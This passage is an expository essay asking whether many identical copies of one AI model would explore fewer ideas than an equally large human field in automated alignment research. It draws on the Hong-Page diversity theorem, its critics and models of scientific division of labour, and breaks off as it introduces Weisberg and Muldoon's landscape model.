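# Cognitive diversity versus copies of one model as a research workforce

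## The question and the ideas needed to weigh it

Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Plans for it usually involve a company training one model that can do the work and running thousands of copies of it. This has no parallel in human science, where a field of the same size contains people with different schooling, habits of thought and rival theories, who disagree about what is worth trying. The question is whether the copies would explore fewer ideas than those people and, if so, whether that would matter. It concerns cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people or systems represent and approach a problem. This is distinct from demographic diversity, such as differences in age or nationality, and the two don't always go together.

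### The plan to run many copies

The best-known version of the plan appeared in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), an announcement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use "vast amounts of compute" (processing power) to scale up the effort. The ultimate aim was to align superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.

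In an interview that summer, Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that recruiting AI "scales so much better and faster than humans do", because one need only buy more GPUs, the chips that run AI models. He hoped for automated researchers that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". A person needs 52 weeks for a year's work, so each thousand years of work in a week equals the output of 52,000 people. He also spoke of "millions of virtual human equivalents or something", which suggests that these figures were rough. With Wiblin, who interviewed him that summer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike measured the workforce in compute rather than headcount, saying that once a virtual alignment researcher exists, one should use a great deal of compute to "run that researcher a lot".

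In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for the plan more fully. He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work in very little time, and human researchers are "slow, and scarce". An alignment MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP, which would then do the rest of the work faster. Carlsmith claims only that automated research can go "quickly, and at scale", without specifying a number of instances.

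The plan is still current. Leike (2026), writing from Anthropic in *Alignment is not solved*, described the goal as a model "that's as good as us at alignment research" and that people can trust to do it. Pachocki (2026), at OpenAI, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the first of the company's three priorities includes building an automated AI researcher and iterating with it on the alignment problem.

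Leike (2026) argues that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher can too. But the humans who did so would be a whole field, in which most people get nowhere and a few make progress by routes their colleagues thought unpromising. Ten thousand copies of a model that equals one strong researcher may not equal ten thousand strong researchers. This worry applies less to Carlsmith's version of the argument, because it keeps human researchers and other AI systems working alongside the MVP.

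Leike offered something like an answer in 2023, when he told Filan that a model has seen "the whole range of everything humans have said" and can sample from all of it, whereas an individual typically cannot. This may well be right, but it compares the model with a single human or a small group, not with a field. His two examples were image generators and a base model, which is a language model before the further training that turns it into an assistant. The systems that now do research have had that training.

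### What copies have in common

A copy, or instance, is one running session of an AI model. All copies of a model have the same weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to any input. They therefore also share training data and post-training, the later stage in which developers shape the model's behaviour with examples, ratings and rewards. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a research programme that runs multiple instances of one agent alongside human researchers. It argues that the instances' shared weights, architecture, data and training pressure may make their output more correlated than human work.

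Copies can still behave differently, for several reasons:

- The prompt, the instructions at the start of a session, can send each copy in its own direction. Giving copies different starting directions on purpose is called seeding.
- The context, all the text that a copy has before it as it works, soon diverges if one copy reads papers on statistics and another reads a failed experiment's logs.
- Chance plays a part at every step. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random, so two copies with the same prompt can part ways within a sentence.
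- Over a long project each copy may also build up notes and code that the others lack.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used several of these at once. Each copy had a slightly different starting prompt and its own workspace, but the copies could share findings through a common forum and code store.

It is hard to judge how much difference this makes. A prompt can change which of a model's habits come into play, but it cannot by itself add a technique that the model has no grasp of. Reading and running experiments can add one. A copy that has just run an experiment has information that was not in any model's training data, so what a copy can come up with does not depend on its weights alone.

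Human researchers are hardly independent of one another either, so the comparison is between two degrees of similarity. Researchers read the same journals and learn from the same supervisors, and Bowkis and colleagues count the shared biases of human reviewers among the sources of correlated error.

### Breadth of search

A research group can fail because nobody tries the approach that would have worked (a failure of breadth), or because somebody tries it and botches it (a failure of ability). It can also accept a wrong result because everyone who checks it makes the same mistake (a failure of independence of error). Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, a more capable model botches fewer attempts, but a thousand copies of it may still overlook the same error.

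Breadth has a simple measure in coverage, the share of problems (or of possible approaches) that at least one attempt in a group reaches. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and that N attempts are independent. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose an approach works once in a hundred tries (p = 0.01) and 500 researchers each try it once (N = 500). Any one researcher will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 99.3%. These numbers are invented, as are all those in the examples below.

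Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the needed approach is outside the model's repertoire, so no copy would ever find it. The chance of success falls to about 70%, and adding more copies does not raise it.

| Independent attempts | Approach certainly within the repertoire | 30% chance that it lies outside |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 27.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 44.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 69.5% |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | 70.0% |

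Ability enters the formula as p. Doubling it to 0.02 helps a good deal when attempts are few: with 50 attempts, the figure in the last column rises from 27.6% to 44.5%. With 5,000 attempts it changes nothing, because the only obstacle left is the gap in the repertoire. A second model with a different gap would help there. If 250 of the 500 attempts went to a model of equal ability whose 30% gap had nothing to do with the first model's, the chance of success would rise from about 70% to 87%. (Unrelated gaps are a generous assumption for models that learned from much the same text.)

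This is also why the success rate of a single attempt is a poor guide to what many copies can do. A model might average a 1% success rate per attempt across a hundred problems. 500 copies will solve nearly all of them if each attempt has a 1% chance on every problem, but only one if the model always solves that problem and never solves the other ninety-nine.

Coverage is hard to observe when nobody knows the full list of possible approaches. An observer can instead sort a group's attempts into method families, which are broad categories of research approach, and use Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the attempts are spread across them. If a share q of the attempts falls in a given family, that family contributes q × log₂(1/q), and the entropy is the sum over all families, in bits. Nine researchers working in nine different families have an entropy of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If six work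 in one family and the other three each work in a family of their own, the entropy is 1.45 bits, about the same as an even spread over 2.7 families. If all nine work in the same family, it is zero.

Entropy is a limited measure of diversity because it depends on how finely someone drew the categories. A high score also doesn't prove that the useful family of approaches is among those tried. Nine people who each tried a different family would score high even if all nine failed.

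### Independence of error

The search formula also assumes that someone can recognise a success. This is easy on outcome-gradable tasks, whose results a program can score automatically, because the group can run every attempt and keep the best. Alignment research has some tasks of this kind, but it also has what researchers call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which experts may disagree. The extreme case is what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where neither experiment nor proof can settle a question in time and the only way to assess an idea is to think about it. A group doing this work has to rely on its members' judgement, so the important question is whether their mistakes are independent.

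Suppose N reviewers each estimate the same quantity, say the probability that a safety method will fail. Each estimate is off by some error. The errors are equally large on average, and any two of them have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the variance of one error (the usual measure of its size) is v, the variance of the error in the group's average is v × (1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For n fully independent reviewers it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as the larger, correlated group:

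N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

At r = 0.1, a correlation that most people would call weak, 1,000 sources are worth about 10 independent ones. The first hundred are already worth 9.2, so the other nine hundred add less than one. A group of any size is worth at most 1/r independent sources. A human panel of 1,000 with r = 0.02 would be worth more, about 48, but still far less than its headcount.

This formula applies to averaging estimates, not to search. In search one success is enough, and the 499 failures use up only time and money because they aren't averaged with the success. It would be a mistake to apply the effective number to a search and conclude that 1,000 copies have only ten ideas between them. It would also be a mistake to treat 99.3% coverage as a sign that the copies are reliable judges.

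Both kinds of work appear in Leike's 2026 essay. If models turn out to lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, Leike suggests letting them try lots of things, filtering the findings, and then having them replicate the most interesting results many times. Trying lots of things is search, which copies may do well if their repertoire is wide enough. Replication checks for error. Repeated runs by copies of one model will expose a result that came from luck, but if the first copy misread what an experiment measured, the later ones may misread it the same way.

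### What "equally large" can mean

Comparing how much copies explore with how much an equally large human field does requires deciding what "equally large" means. Headcount, the obvious measure, is hard to apply to copies. An operator can start and stop them at will, and a fast instance may do in an hour what takes a person a week, so it is unclear how many people it should count as.

Comparing the two workforces at equal cost is closer to the choice a laboratory faces. The same budget may pay for many more model instances than people, since an agent-hour cost $22 in Anthropic's experiment.

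Experimental compute is the processing power used to run experiments, as distinct from thinking them up. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each AI agent trained its target model for about 30 minutes on a single H200, a data-centre GPU. A human testing the same idea would need the same half-hour of GPU time.

The choice can change which group is more likely to succeed. Suppose every attempt has a 0.01 probability of success, the human field has no gap in its repertoire, and the copies have the 30% gap from before. With 1,000 people, 1,000 copies and one attempt each, the people are almost certain to succeed, while the copies have a 70% chance. If one person costs as much as ten copies, the money for 1,000 copies pays for only 100 people, whose chance is 63%, lower than the copies' 70%. But if the laboratory has GPUs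 for only 100 experiments, whoever proposes them, the people have a 63% chance and the copies have a 44% chance.

The right comparison depends on the research. Carlsmith thinks alignment experiments often need much less compute than experiments aimed at making AI more capable, which would favour the comparison by cost. He adds that this could change quickly if researchers had to test different ways of pretraining, which is the first and usually most expensive stage of training a model.

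## Hong and Page's model, in which varied teams beat the best performers

The economist Lu Hong and the complex-systems researcher Scott Page made a widely cited argument for variety over individual ability. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, compared a team of the best individual performers from a large pool with a team drawn from the same pool at random. In their computer simulation, the random team did better. They also proved a theorem that gives conditions under which this must happen, and they summed up both results as "diversity trumps ability", where "diversity" meant cognitive diversity.

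In the proof, the team of top performers loses because it consists of identical copies of the best problem solver, so the proof is directly relevant to a workforce of copies.

### The simulation

The simulation uses a ring of 2,000 points, each of which stands for one possible solution to a problem. Each point has a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a point with a high value. An agent is a heuristic, a rule for moving from one solution to another. It consists of three different step sizes, each between 1 and 12, in a fixed order, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents.

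Hong and Page give the example of the agent (1, 4, 11) on a smaller ring of 200 points. From point 194, it first checks the point one step clockwise, 195. If 195 has a higher value, the agent moves there. Otherwise it checks four steps ahead, at 198. If 198 is higher, it moves there and checks eleven steps further on, which takes it past point 200 to point 9. It keeps cycling through its three step sizes until none of them leads to a higher value. It then stops at a local optimum for that agent, a solution it cannot improve by its own steps, although a better one may exist elsewhere.

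An agent's score is the average value of its stopping points over all possible starts. If n is the number of points and φ(i) is the point where agent φ stops after starting from i, the score is

E(V; φ) = (1/n) × [V(φ(1)) + V(φ(2)) + … + V(φ(n))].

The agents in a team take turns searching. The first searches until it is stuck, the next starts from that point, and they keep cycling through the team until no member can find an improvement. So a team can get stuck only at a point that is a local optimum for every member.

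In the single run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the ten best agents averaged 87.1 individually and reached 93.2 as a team. Ten random agents averaged only 85.6 individually, but as a team they reached 94.7. The pattern held when the researchers averaged over 50 runs, doubled the size of the team, or allowed step sizes up to 20:

| Team size | Largest step | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
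| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best agents lose because they are alike. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with teams of nine and listed the best agents on ten rings. On one ring, the nine best agents all used step sizes of 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve possible sizes, while nine random agents use about eleven on average.

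This matters because of how a random ring traps a team. A team with m different step sizes is stuck at a point if that point is higher than all m points within reach, which happens with probability 1/(m + 1). A single agent, with three step sizes, is therefore stuck at one point in four. A team with five sizes is stuck at one point in six, and a team with eleven at one in twelve. (These odds assume that nobody chose the step sizes to suit the ring, so they are a little unfair to the high scorers.)

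One limit on what the simulation can show about copies is that its agents hardly vary in ability. In the run above, the best agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, a gap of three points, while working in a team added six points to the best agents' score and nine to the random agents'. A pool with some very weak agents might have given a different result.

Neither team contained copies; the ten best agents were closely related but all different. Ten copies of the best agent would have scored 87.3, the same as it scored alone, because each copy would have started where the previous one stopped and found nothing better. In this model, a team of closely related agents therefore scores much closer to a random team than to a team of copies.

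### The theorem and its proof

The theorem drops the ring and the step sizes. X is now any finite set of solutions, and V gives each solution a value between 0 and 1. Exactly one solution, x*, has the value 1. An agent is a function φ that sends each starting point x to the point φ(x) where the agent's search ends. Hong and Page assume the following about the agents in the pool:

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
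|---|---|---|
| No losses | An agent never ends at a solution worse than the one it started from. | V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x |
| No second wind | An agent that searches again from its stopping point stays there. | φ(φ(x)) = φ(x) for every x |
| Difficulty | No agent finds the best solution from every start. | For every φ there is an x with φ(x) ≠ x* |
| Diversity | At every solution except the best, at least one agent in the pool can move on. | For every x ≠ x* there is a φ with φ(x) ≠ x |
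| Uniqueness | One agent has a higher average score than all the others. | E(V; φ) has a single maximizer, φ* |

They also assume that every solution has some chance of being the starting point, that every agent has some chance of being drawn, and that the same agent can be drawn many times. As in the simulation, a team stops only where all its members are stuck.

According to the theorem, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, for which a team of N₁ randomly drawn agents does better than a team of the N₁ individually best agents out of N drawn.

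The proof has a separate argument for each team. For the random team, at least one agent in the pool can move on from any given solution short of the best, x*. If m is the chance of drawing the pool's least likely agent, each draw has at most a 1 − m chance of producing an agent that is stuck at that solution. The chance that all n agents are stuck there is therefore at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Since there are finitely many solutions at which to get stuck, a large enough random team will almost surely reach x* from any start, so its score approaches 1.

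As the draw gets larger, the best agent, φ*, makes up a roughly constant share of it, so the draw eventually contains more than N₁ copies of φ*. The team of top performers then consists of N₁ copies of φ*. An agent that searches again from its own stopping point stays there, so the copies together score the same as one copy, which is less than 1 by the difficulty assumption.

Hong and Page describe the identical copies as an artifact of keeping X finite. In their general version, the top performers become similar but not necessarily identical. That version is more realistic for a human team, but the version with identical copies is more realistic for an AI workforce, because a laboratory that picks its best model and runs it N₁ times has deliberately built the team that loses in the theorem.

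### An example with four states

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, three agents search among four solutions. The solutions A, B, C and D are worth 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and a search is equally likely to start at any of them. The table shows where each agent's search ends.

| Start (value) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | C | A | B |
| B (0.4) | C | B | B |
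| C (0.8) | C | D | C |
| D (1) | D | D | D |
| Mean score | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

All the theorem's assumptions hold here. Agent 1 is clearly the best of the three, but it always gets stuck at C, so a thousand copies of it still score 0.85. Adding agent 2, which has the lowest score, raises the team's score to 1 because agent 2 can move on from C.

Agents 2 and 3 differ from each other just as much, but together they score only 0.7, less than agent 1 alone, because neither can leave B. Variety helped agent 1 because it supplied the missing step from C to D. Any other kind of variety would not have helped. Agent 3, for example, adds nothing to agent 1.

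The theorem's conclusion also depends on team size. If each agent is equally likely in every draw, a random pair scores 0.80 on average, which is worse than two copies of agent 1. A random team of three averages 0.87, and a random team of ten averages 0.99 because 97% of teams of ten contain both agent 1 and agent 2. The best ten out of sixty draws will almost certainly be ten copies of agent 1, which score 0.85.

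### What changes when copies act by chance

The weak point of the analogy with language models is the second assumption in the table, φ(φ(x)) = φ(x). Agents in the theorem are deterministic, so a copy that starts where another stopped makes no further progress. Copies of a language model can behave differently, so one may get past a point where another stopped.

If each copy of agent 1 has an independent 0.05 probability of getting from C to D, the chance that at least one of fifty copies gets there is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The team's mean score then rises from 0.85 to 0.99, the same as that of ten random agents.

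This small change removes the part of the proof that made copies lose, so the theorem no longer separates the two teams. If a model has any chance of moving on from every point short of the best, enough copies of it will also reach the best solution eventually. The question is then how many copies that takes. With an escape probability of 0.05, 45 copies have a 90% chance of success. With 0.0005, the same chance requires about 4,600 copies, although a single copy of agent 2 would succeed at once. If the escape probability is exactly zero, the theorem applies again in full.

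This works only if the copies' chances are independent. If the 5% is instead the chance that the model can find the step to D at all, then either all the copies find it or none do, and fifty have the same 5% chance as one. Real cases probably lie in between. Two copies may word their answers differently and still get stuck at the same point.

### Whether the theorem is trivial

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) of the University of California, Davis, argues that the theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. She illustrates this with dice. Each face of a die stands for one of six agents, and agent 1 is the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every face, so the random team contains all six agents, who by assumption always find the best solution together.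 Ten thousand throws will include more than fifty 1s, so the "best fifty" are all copies of agent 1, which by assumption sometimes fail. The random team's win therefore follows from the assumptions.

This is a fair description of the proof. It also shows that the theorem's random team wins because it includes the whole pool, including agent 1, not because it is a varied selection from the pool. The theorem implies nothing about a team that contains only part of the pool. But being easy to prove does not make the theorem false, and Grim and colleagues treat the simulation, not the theorem, as the core of Hong and Page's case. They also cite a 2017 reply in which Daniel Kuehn argues that most of Thompson's criticisms do little to undermine the way political theorists use the result.

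Thompson did find a gap in the theorem, which fails as published if two solutions can have the same value. In her counterexample, four solutions have the values 1, 2, 2 and 3. From either solution with value 2, some agent can move, as the diversity assumption requires, but only to the other solution with value 2, so no agent reaches the best solution from there. The theorem holds if ties are ruled out.

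Page replied in a note titled "Ability Can Trump Diversity (It also may not)", printed at the end of *Mathematicians refute oft-cited 'diversity trumps ability' study*, an article on the campus news site The College Fix. The title is much more modest than Page's 2007 book *The Difference*, which, as Thompson quotes it, compares the claim's truth to that of 1 + 1 = 2. Page acknowledged that the paper had left out the assumption about ties, but pointed out that exact ties have zero probability if the values are random. He also described the theorem's conditions as strong and presented the simulation as evidence that random teams often win when those conditions aren't met, too.

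The simulation doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Thompson considers the second-highest point on the ring of 2,000. If the highest point is not among the next 20, every agent in the pool gets stuck at the second-highest, and the diversity assumption fails. This happens on about 99% of rings, because only 20 of the 1,999 other points are close enough. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly explain the simulation, and the two have to be judged separately.

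Thompson's most interesting objection for a workforce of copies concerns cloning. Thompson writes that to apply the theorem to hiring, an employer would have to be able to make large numbers of clones of each applicant. Ten people painting a house would divide up the walls, but ten copies of one algorithm "will paint the same wall ten times over". This criticism is hard to answer when the theorem is applied to people. For AI, the cloning assumption is no longer absurd, because the plan to automate alignment research involves exactly that. But unlike the copies in the theorem, copies of a language model can divide up the walls if someone, or one of the copies, assigns them.

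### Diversity or just randomness

Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result as Hong and Page, but suggested that the random team may have won because it was random, not because it was diverse. Computer scientists have long known that adding randomness can improve an algorithm. To test this explanation, Thompson built teams of ten that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. All of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

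The problem is how Hong and Page measure diversity. They compare two agents position by position and calculate the share of positions that differ. By this measure, the agents (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) have maximum diversity, even though they use the same three step sizes. A team can therefore get a perfect diversity score while using few of the available step sizes.

Grim and colleagues instead measured a team's diversity by how many of the possible step sizes its members had between them. Teams designed to have as many as possible did significantly better than random teams, which should not have happened if randomness explained the random teams' success. Daniel Singer, a member of the group, argued in a separate 2019 paper that diverse teams are clearly stronger than random ones on some measures of diversity.

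The reply is convincing for Hong and Page's model. Two copies of a language model with different instructions may be like (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6), trying the same few methods in a different order. A measure that compares their outputs on the surface would still count them as diverse. In the simulation, deliberately spreading a team over the available methods worked better than leaving the spread to chance, which gives some support to seeding copies with different starting directions.

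### When skill carries over from one problem to the next

On Hong and Page's rings, neighbouring points have unrelated values, so an agent that does well on one ring is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" agents might better be called the luckiest. They argue that an expert is someone who can be expected to do well on new questions of the same kind, and that the original model contains no such agents.

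They first confirmed the original result. Over 1,000 random rings, nine random agents averaged 94.82 and the nine best averaged 92.53, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. They then made the rings smoother by drawing random values only for points some distance apart, rather than for every point, and joining them with straight lines. With a smoothing factor of 10, the random values are about ten points apart on average, so the ring has slopes that an agent can climb.

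As the rings became smoother, the random team's advantage shrank, and beyond a factor of 4 the team of best agents scored higher. Its margin was small (0.760 against 0.756 at a factor of 6, on a scale from 0 to 1) but consistent. On these smoother rings, an agent's score on one ring also began to predict its score on another of equal smoothness. At a factor of 10, nearly all the successful agents combined a step of 1, which lets an agent climb the slope it is on, with a step of 12, the longest available, which can take it across a valley.

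Further changes to the model favored random teams again. With a smoothing factor of 8, random teams regained the lead once agents could use step sizes up to 24, and Grim and colleagues found a rough rule that this happens when the largest step is about three times the smoothing factor. A larger pool of methods leaves more for a team of similar experts to miss. Random teams also gained from being larger and from searching simultaneously, with all members starting at the same point and then moving to the best point anyone had found. Hong and Page had reported that it did not seem to matter whether agents searched in turn or simultaneously, but it mattered a great deal on smoother rings.

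It isn't clear which of these settings most resembles alignment research. A strong language model is good at many different problems, so it is much more like the experts on the smooth rings than the lucky agents on the random ones. That favours relying on the most capable model. But thousands of copies sharing their findings would form a large team that searches simultaneously, and both of those features favoured random teams. Grim and colleagues also found that teams mixing top performers with random agents did better in many respects than teams of either kind alone.

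The winning experts on the smooth rings were nine different agents with similar methods, so these results don't support using identical copies. Nine copies of the best agent would have scored no higher than that agent alone.

### What happens without clones

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, counts ten assumptions in the theorem, several of which Hong and Page left implicit. Two of them are that every agent has infinitely many identical copies and that all agents agree on the value of every solution. Romaniega gives counterexamples in which diversity no longer wins once technical assumptions of this kind are removed, and proves a similar theorem, without identical copies, in which ability trumps diversity. On this reading, the original theorem depends on having someone who can make progress where the others are stuck, rather than on diversity.

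Without clones, choosing at random in the four-state example does no better on average than choosing the best performers. Suppose there is only one of each agent and the task is to choose two. The two with the best individual scores, agents 1 and 3, together score 0.85. The three possible pairs score 1, 0.85 and 0.7, so a random pair also averages 0.85.

A small change in the value of C can change which pair does better. If C is worth 0.9 instead of 0.8, the best two score 0.925 and a random pair averages 0.875. If C is worth only 0.7, the best two score 0.775, and a random pair does better on average, at 0.825. The result depends on how good the solution is where the best agent gets stuck. When that solution is nearly as good as the best one, a complementary colleague can add little.

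Romaniega is right that the theorem biases the comparison against ability by filling the able team with clones. This is a serious objection when the theorem is applied to juries or parliaments. It is weaker when the theorem is applied to a laboratory deciding whether to run one model many times, because that team really would consist of clones, and the laboratory could instead use a mixed team that includes the same model.

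The assumption that all agents value solutions alike is more troubling for alignment research. In the theorem, every agent recognises an improvement when it finds one and never makes things worse, so adding a member can only help. On a fuzzy task, an agent might miss an improvement or make things worse. If one member of a team wrongly believed that B was better than D, it would spoil a finished solution. A more varied team is more likely to include someone who can get from C to D, but it may also be more likely to include someone who makes that mistake. The model covers breadth of search and ability, but not independence of error.

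### A model in which copies can help

The theorem's assumptions make a second copy of an agent worthless. Geller and Misiurewicz set out to avoid this in *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), also published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. They think the main deficiency of Hong and Page's model is that its high-ability teams are basically clones of one agent.

Their model has n skills. A problem is a set of p of these skills, any one of which might solve it, so problems with a larger p are easier. An agent's strength in a skill, between 0 and 1, is its probability of making progress when it uses that skill on a problem where the skill is relevant. These probabilities are independent. If two agents have strengths s and t in a skill, their strength as a team is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − t). Two agents with strength 0.5 in the same skill therefore have a joint strength of 0.75,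 so a second copy helps, but less than the first.

The paper's example has 20 skills and two agents with two skills each. The percentages below follow from the model's formulas and give the average chance of success on the hardest problems (p = 1) and the easiest (p = 20).

| Team | Hardest problems | Easiest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 0.5, same two skills | 7.5% | 93.8% |
| Strength 0.5, different skills | 10.0% | 93.8% |
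| Strength 0.7, same two skills | 9.1% | 99.2% |
| Strength 0.4, different skills | 8.0% | 87.0% |

On the hardest problems, teams with different skills at strength 0.5 beat teams with shared skills at strength 0.7, and even different skills at strength 0.4 beat shared skills at 0.5. On the easiest problems, both results reverse. Having somebody on the team with the right skill matters more than strength when only one skill in twenty will work, and less when almost any skill will. Geller and Misiurewicz present this as a feature of their example, not a general law.

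Larger teams make the limits of copying clearer. On the hardest problems, one agent with two skills at strength 0.5 succeeds 5% of the time, and ten copies of it succeed 10% of the time. A million copies would also succeed 10% of the time, because ten are already almost certain to succeed when one of their two skills is the right one, and cannot succeed otherwise. Ten agents of the same strength, each with two skills that no other agent has, succeed 50% of the time.

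Geller and Misiurewicz also apply the model to defence, where variety matters even more because a team has to stop every one of an attacker's lines of attack. Suppose two defenders can each cover ten of 20 possible lines, with a 70% chance of stopping an attack along any line they cover. If they cover the same ten, they stop an attack along three random lines only 8% of the time. If they cover different ones, they stop it 34% of the time. A shared blind spot hurts defenders more than researchers, who can succeed by any route that works.

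### When copies fail

Hong and Page's results don't establish that diversity generally beats ability. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated two versions of the model in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models provide no reliable evidence about when. Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem's relevance to democracies.

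The model does refute the idea that the best team must consist of the best individuals. Mayo-Wilson, in written comments on the result, compares this with a track coach choosing a relay team. The coach should pick the fastest runners, but Hong and Page show that the same rule can fail for a team of problem solvers. A relay team's time is roughly the sum of its runners' times, so a fast runner is equally useful on any team, whereas a problem solver's usefulness depends on where the others get stuck.

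By this reasoning, copies of one AI model fall short of a mixed team when the AI model gets stuck at a point it is unlikely to get past in the attempts the budget allows, and some other available researcher, human or artificial, could get past it. If the AI model succeeds one time in twenty, a few dozen independent copies will probably be enough, and they may be cheaper than looking for a colleague with different habits.

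Hong and Page's model doesn't provide a language model's escape probability on a real research problem, or the extent to which other language models get stuck at the same points. Both have to be measured, and measuring the second requires tests that mix different language models. Hong and Page also acknowledge that their agents neither communicate nor learn, whereas research copies can do both. The agents also don't choose what to work on, as scientists do in models of whole research communities. They all start at the same point and take whatever improvement their rules allow.

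## Models of a research community dividing its labour

Philosophers have built models of how a scientific community should divide its members among rival approaches, and of what might lead researchers to spread out when nobody is giving orders. Many of these models assume that the researchers are equally able and all choose in the same way. This makes them relevant to copies of one AI model, because when such researchers end up doing different things, the reason cannot be that their minds differ.

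### Competition for credit

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher starts with the eighteenth-century dispute between the phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. He imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist backs the better-supported theory, the whole profession changes sides almost at once. A ruler who wanted chemistry to reach the truth would want some chemists working on each theory, because the evidence is so evenly balanced.

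The mathematics is easier for a choice between two methods of finding the structure of a molecule. Each method has a return function, which gives the probability that it delivers the answer if n people use it. In one of Kitcher's two versions this probability is

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to effort.

Suppose ten researchers are divided between two methods, exactly one of which is right. Method A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and n researchers on the right method succeed with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is Kitcher's function with k = ln 2. The last two columns give each person's chance of winning a prize for the discovery, if everyone using the successful method is equally likely to make it.

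| On A | On B | Community succeeds | Prize chance, each person on A | Prize chance, each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 6.0% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 79.9% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 94.5% | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 96.6% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% | 11.6% | 7.8% |

The tenth researcher on A adds 0.06 percentage points to the community's chance of success, while the first on B adds 20. Even if A were 500 times as likely as B to be right, moving one of the ten to B would raise that chance.

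Researchers who care only about using the method most likely to work will all choose A. The high-minded chemists in Kitcher's story do this, and they never find the structure because only the other method can reveal it. Chemists who want the prize divide between the methods. When all ten are on A, anyone who moves to B raises their own chance of winning it from 6% to 20%. People keep moving until the split is six to four, where nobody gains by switching and the community's chance of success is within half a percentage point of the best possible.

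Strevens (2003) uses the same idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He treats this priority rule as a way of allocating researchers among programmes, and argues that the rule works especially well where a second success adds little to the first.

Self-interest can also lead every researcher to choose the same method. Kitcher's other return function describes methods that need a critical mass. The first few people achieve little, then progress speeds up, and it levels off once enough people are at work. Suppose 100 researchers choose between A and B, whose chances are still 0.6 and 0.4, and each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential. A split of 60 and 40 would be certain to succeed. But if all 100 start on A, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize, and someone who moved to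 B alone would have only 0.13%, so nobody moves. If six people moved together, each would have 0.69%. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors could help here, because they can move a whole group at once. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) examines several other ways in which the priority rule can leave one programme with far too many researchers.

A more basic problem is that Kitcher's model assumes any answer can be recognised as right or wrong. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the reward system depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the priority rule systematically discourages researchers from checking. This matters little when everyone can verify the answer, as with the structure of a molecule, but much more on a fuzzy task, where a community could divide its members perfectly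 among the methods and still reward the wrong answer.

The researchers in Kitcher's model also need to know how likely each method is to work and how its prospects change with the number of people using it. Kitcher replies that this assumption only idealises real scientists' rough sense that too many people are using one method or too few another. This reply seems fair when there are two well-known methods, but is harder to accept when nobody yet knows what the methods are.

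### Searching an unknown landscape

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, removed this knowledge. Their simulated scientists explore a grid of 101 by 101 patches, each of which stands for one approach to a research topic. The height of a patch is the significance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills, and scientists know only the patches that they have visited or that they can see from the traces of others nearby. They follow one of three rules:

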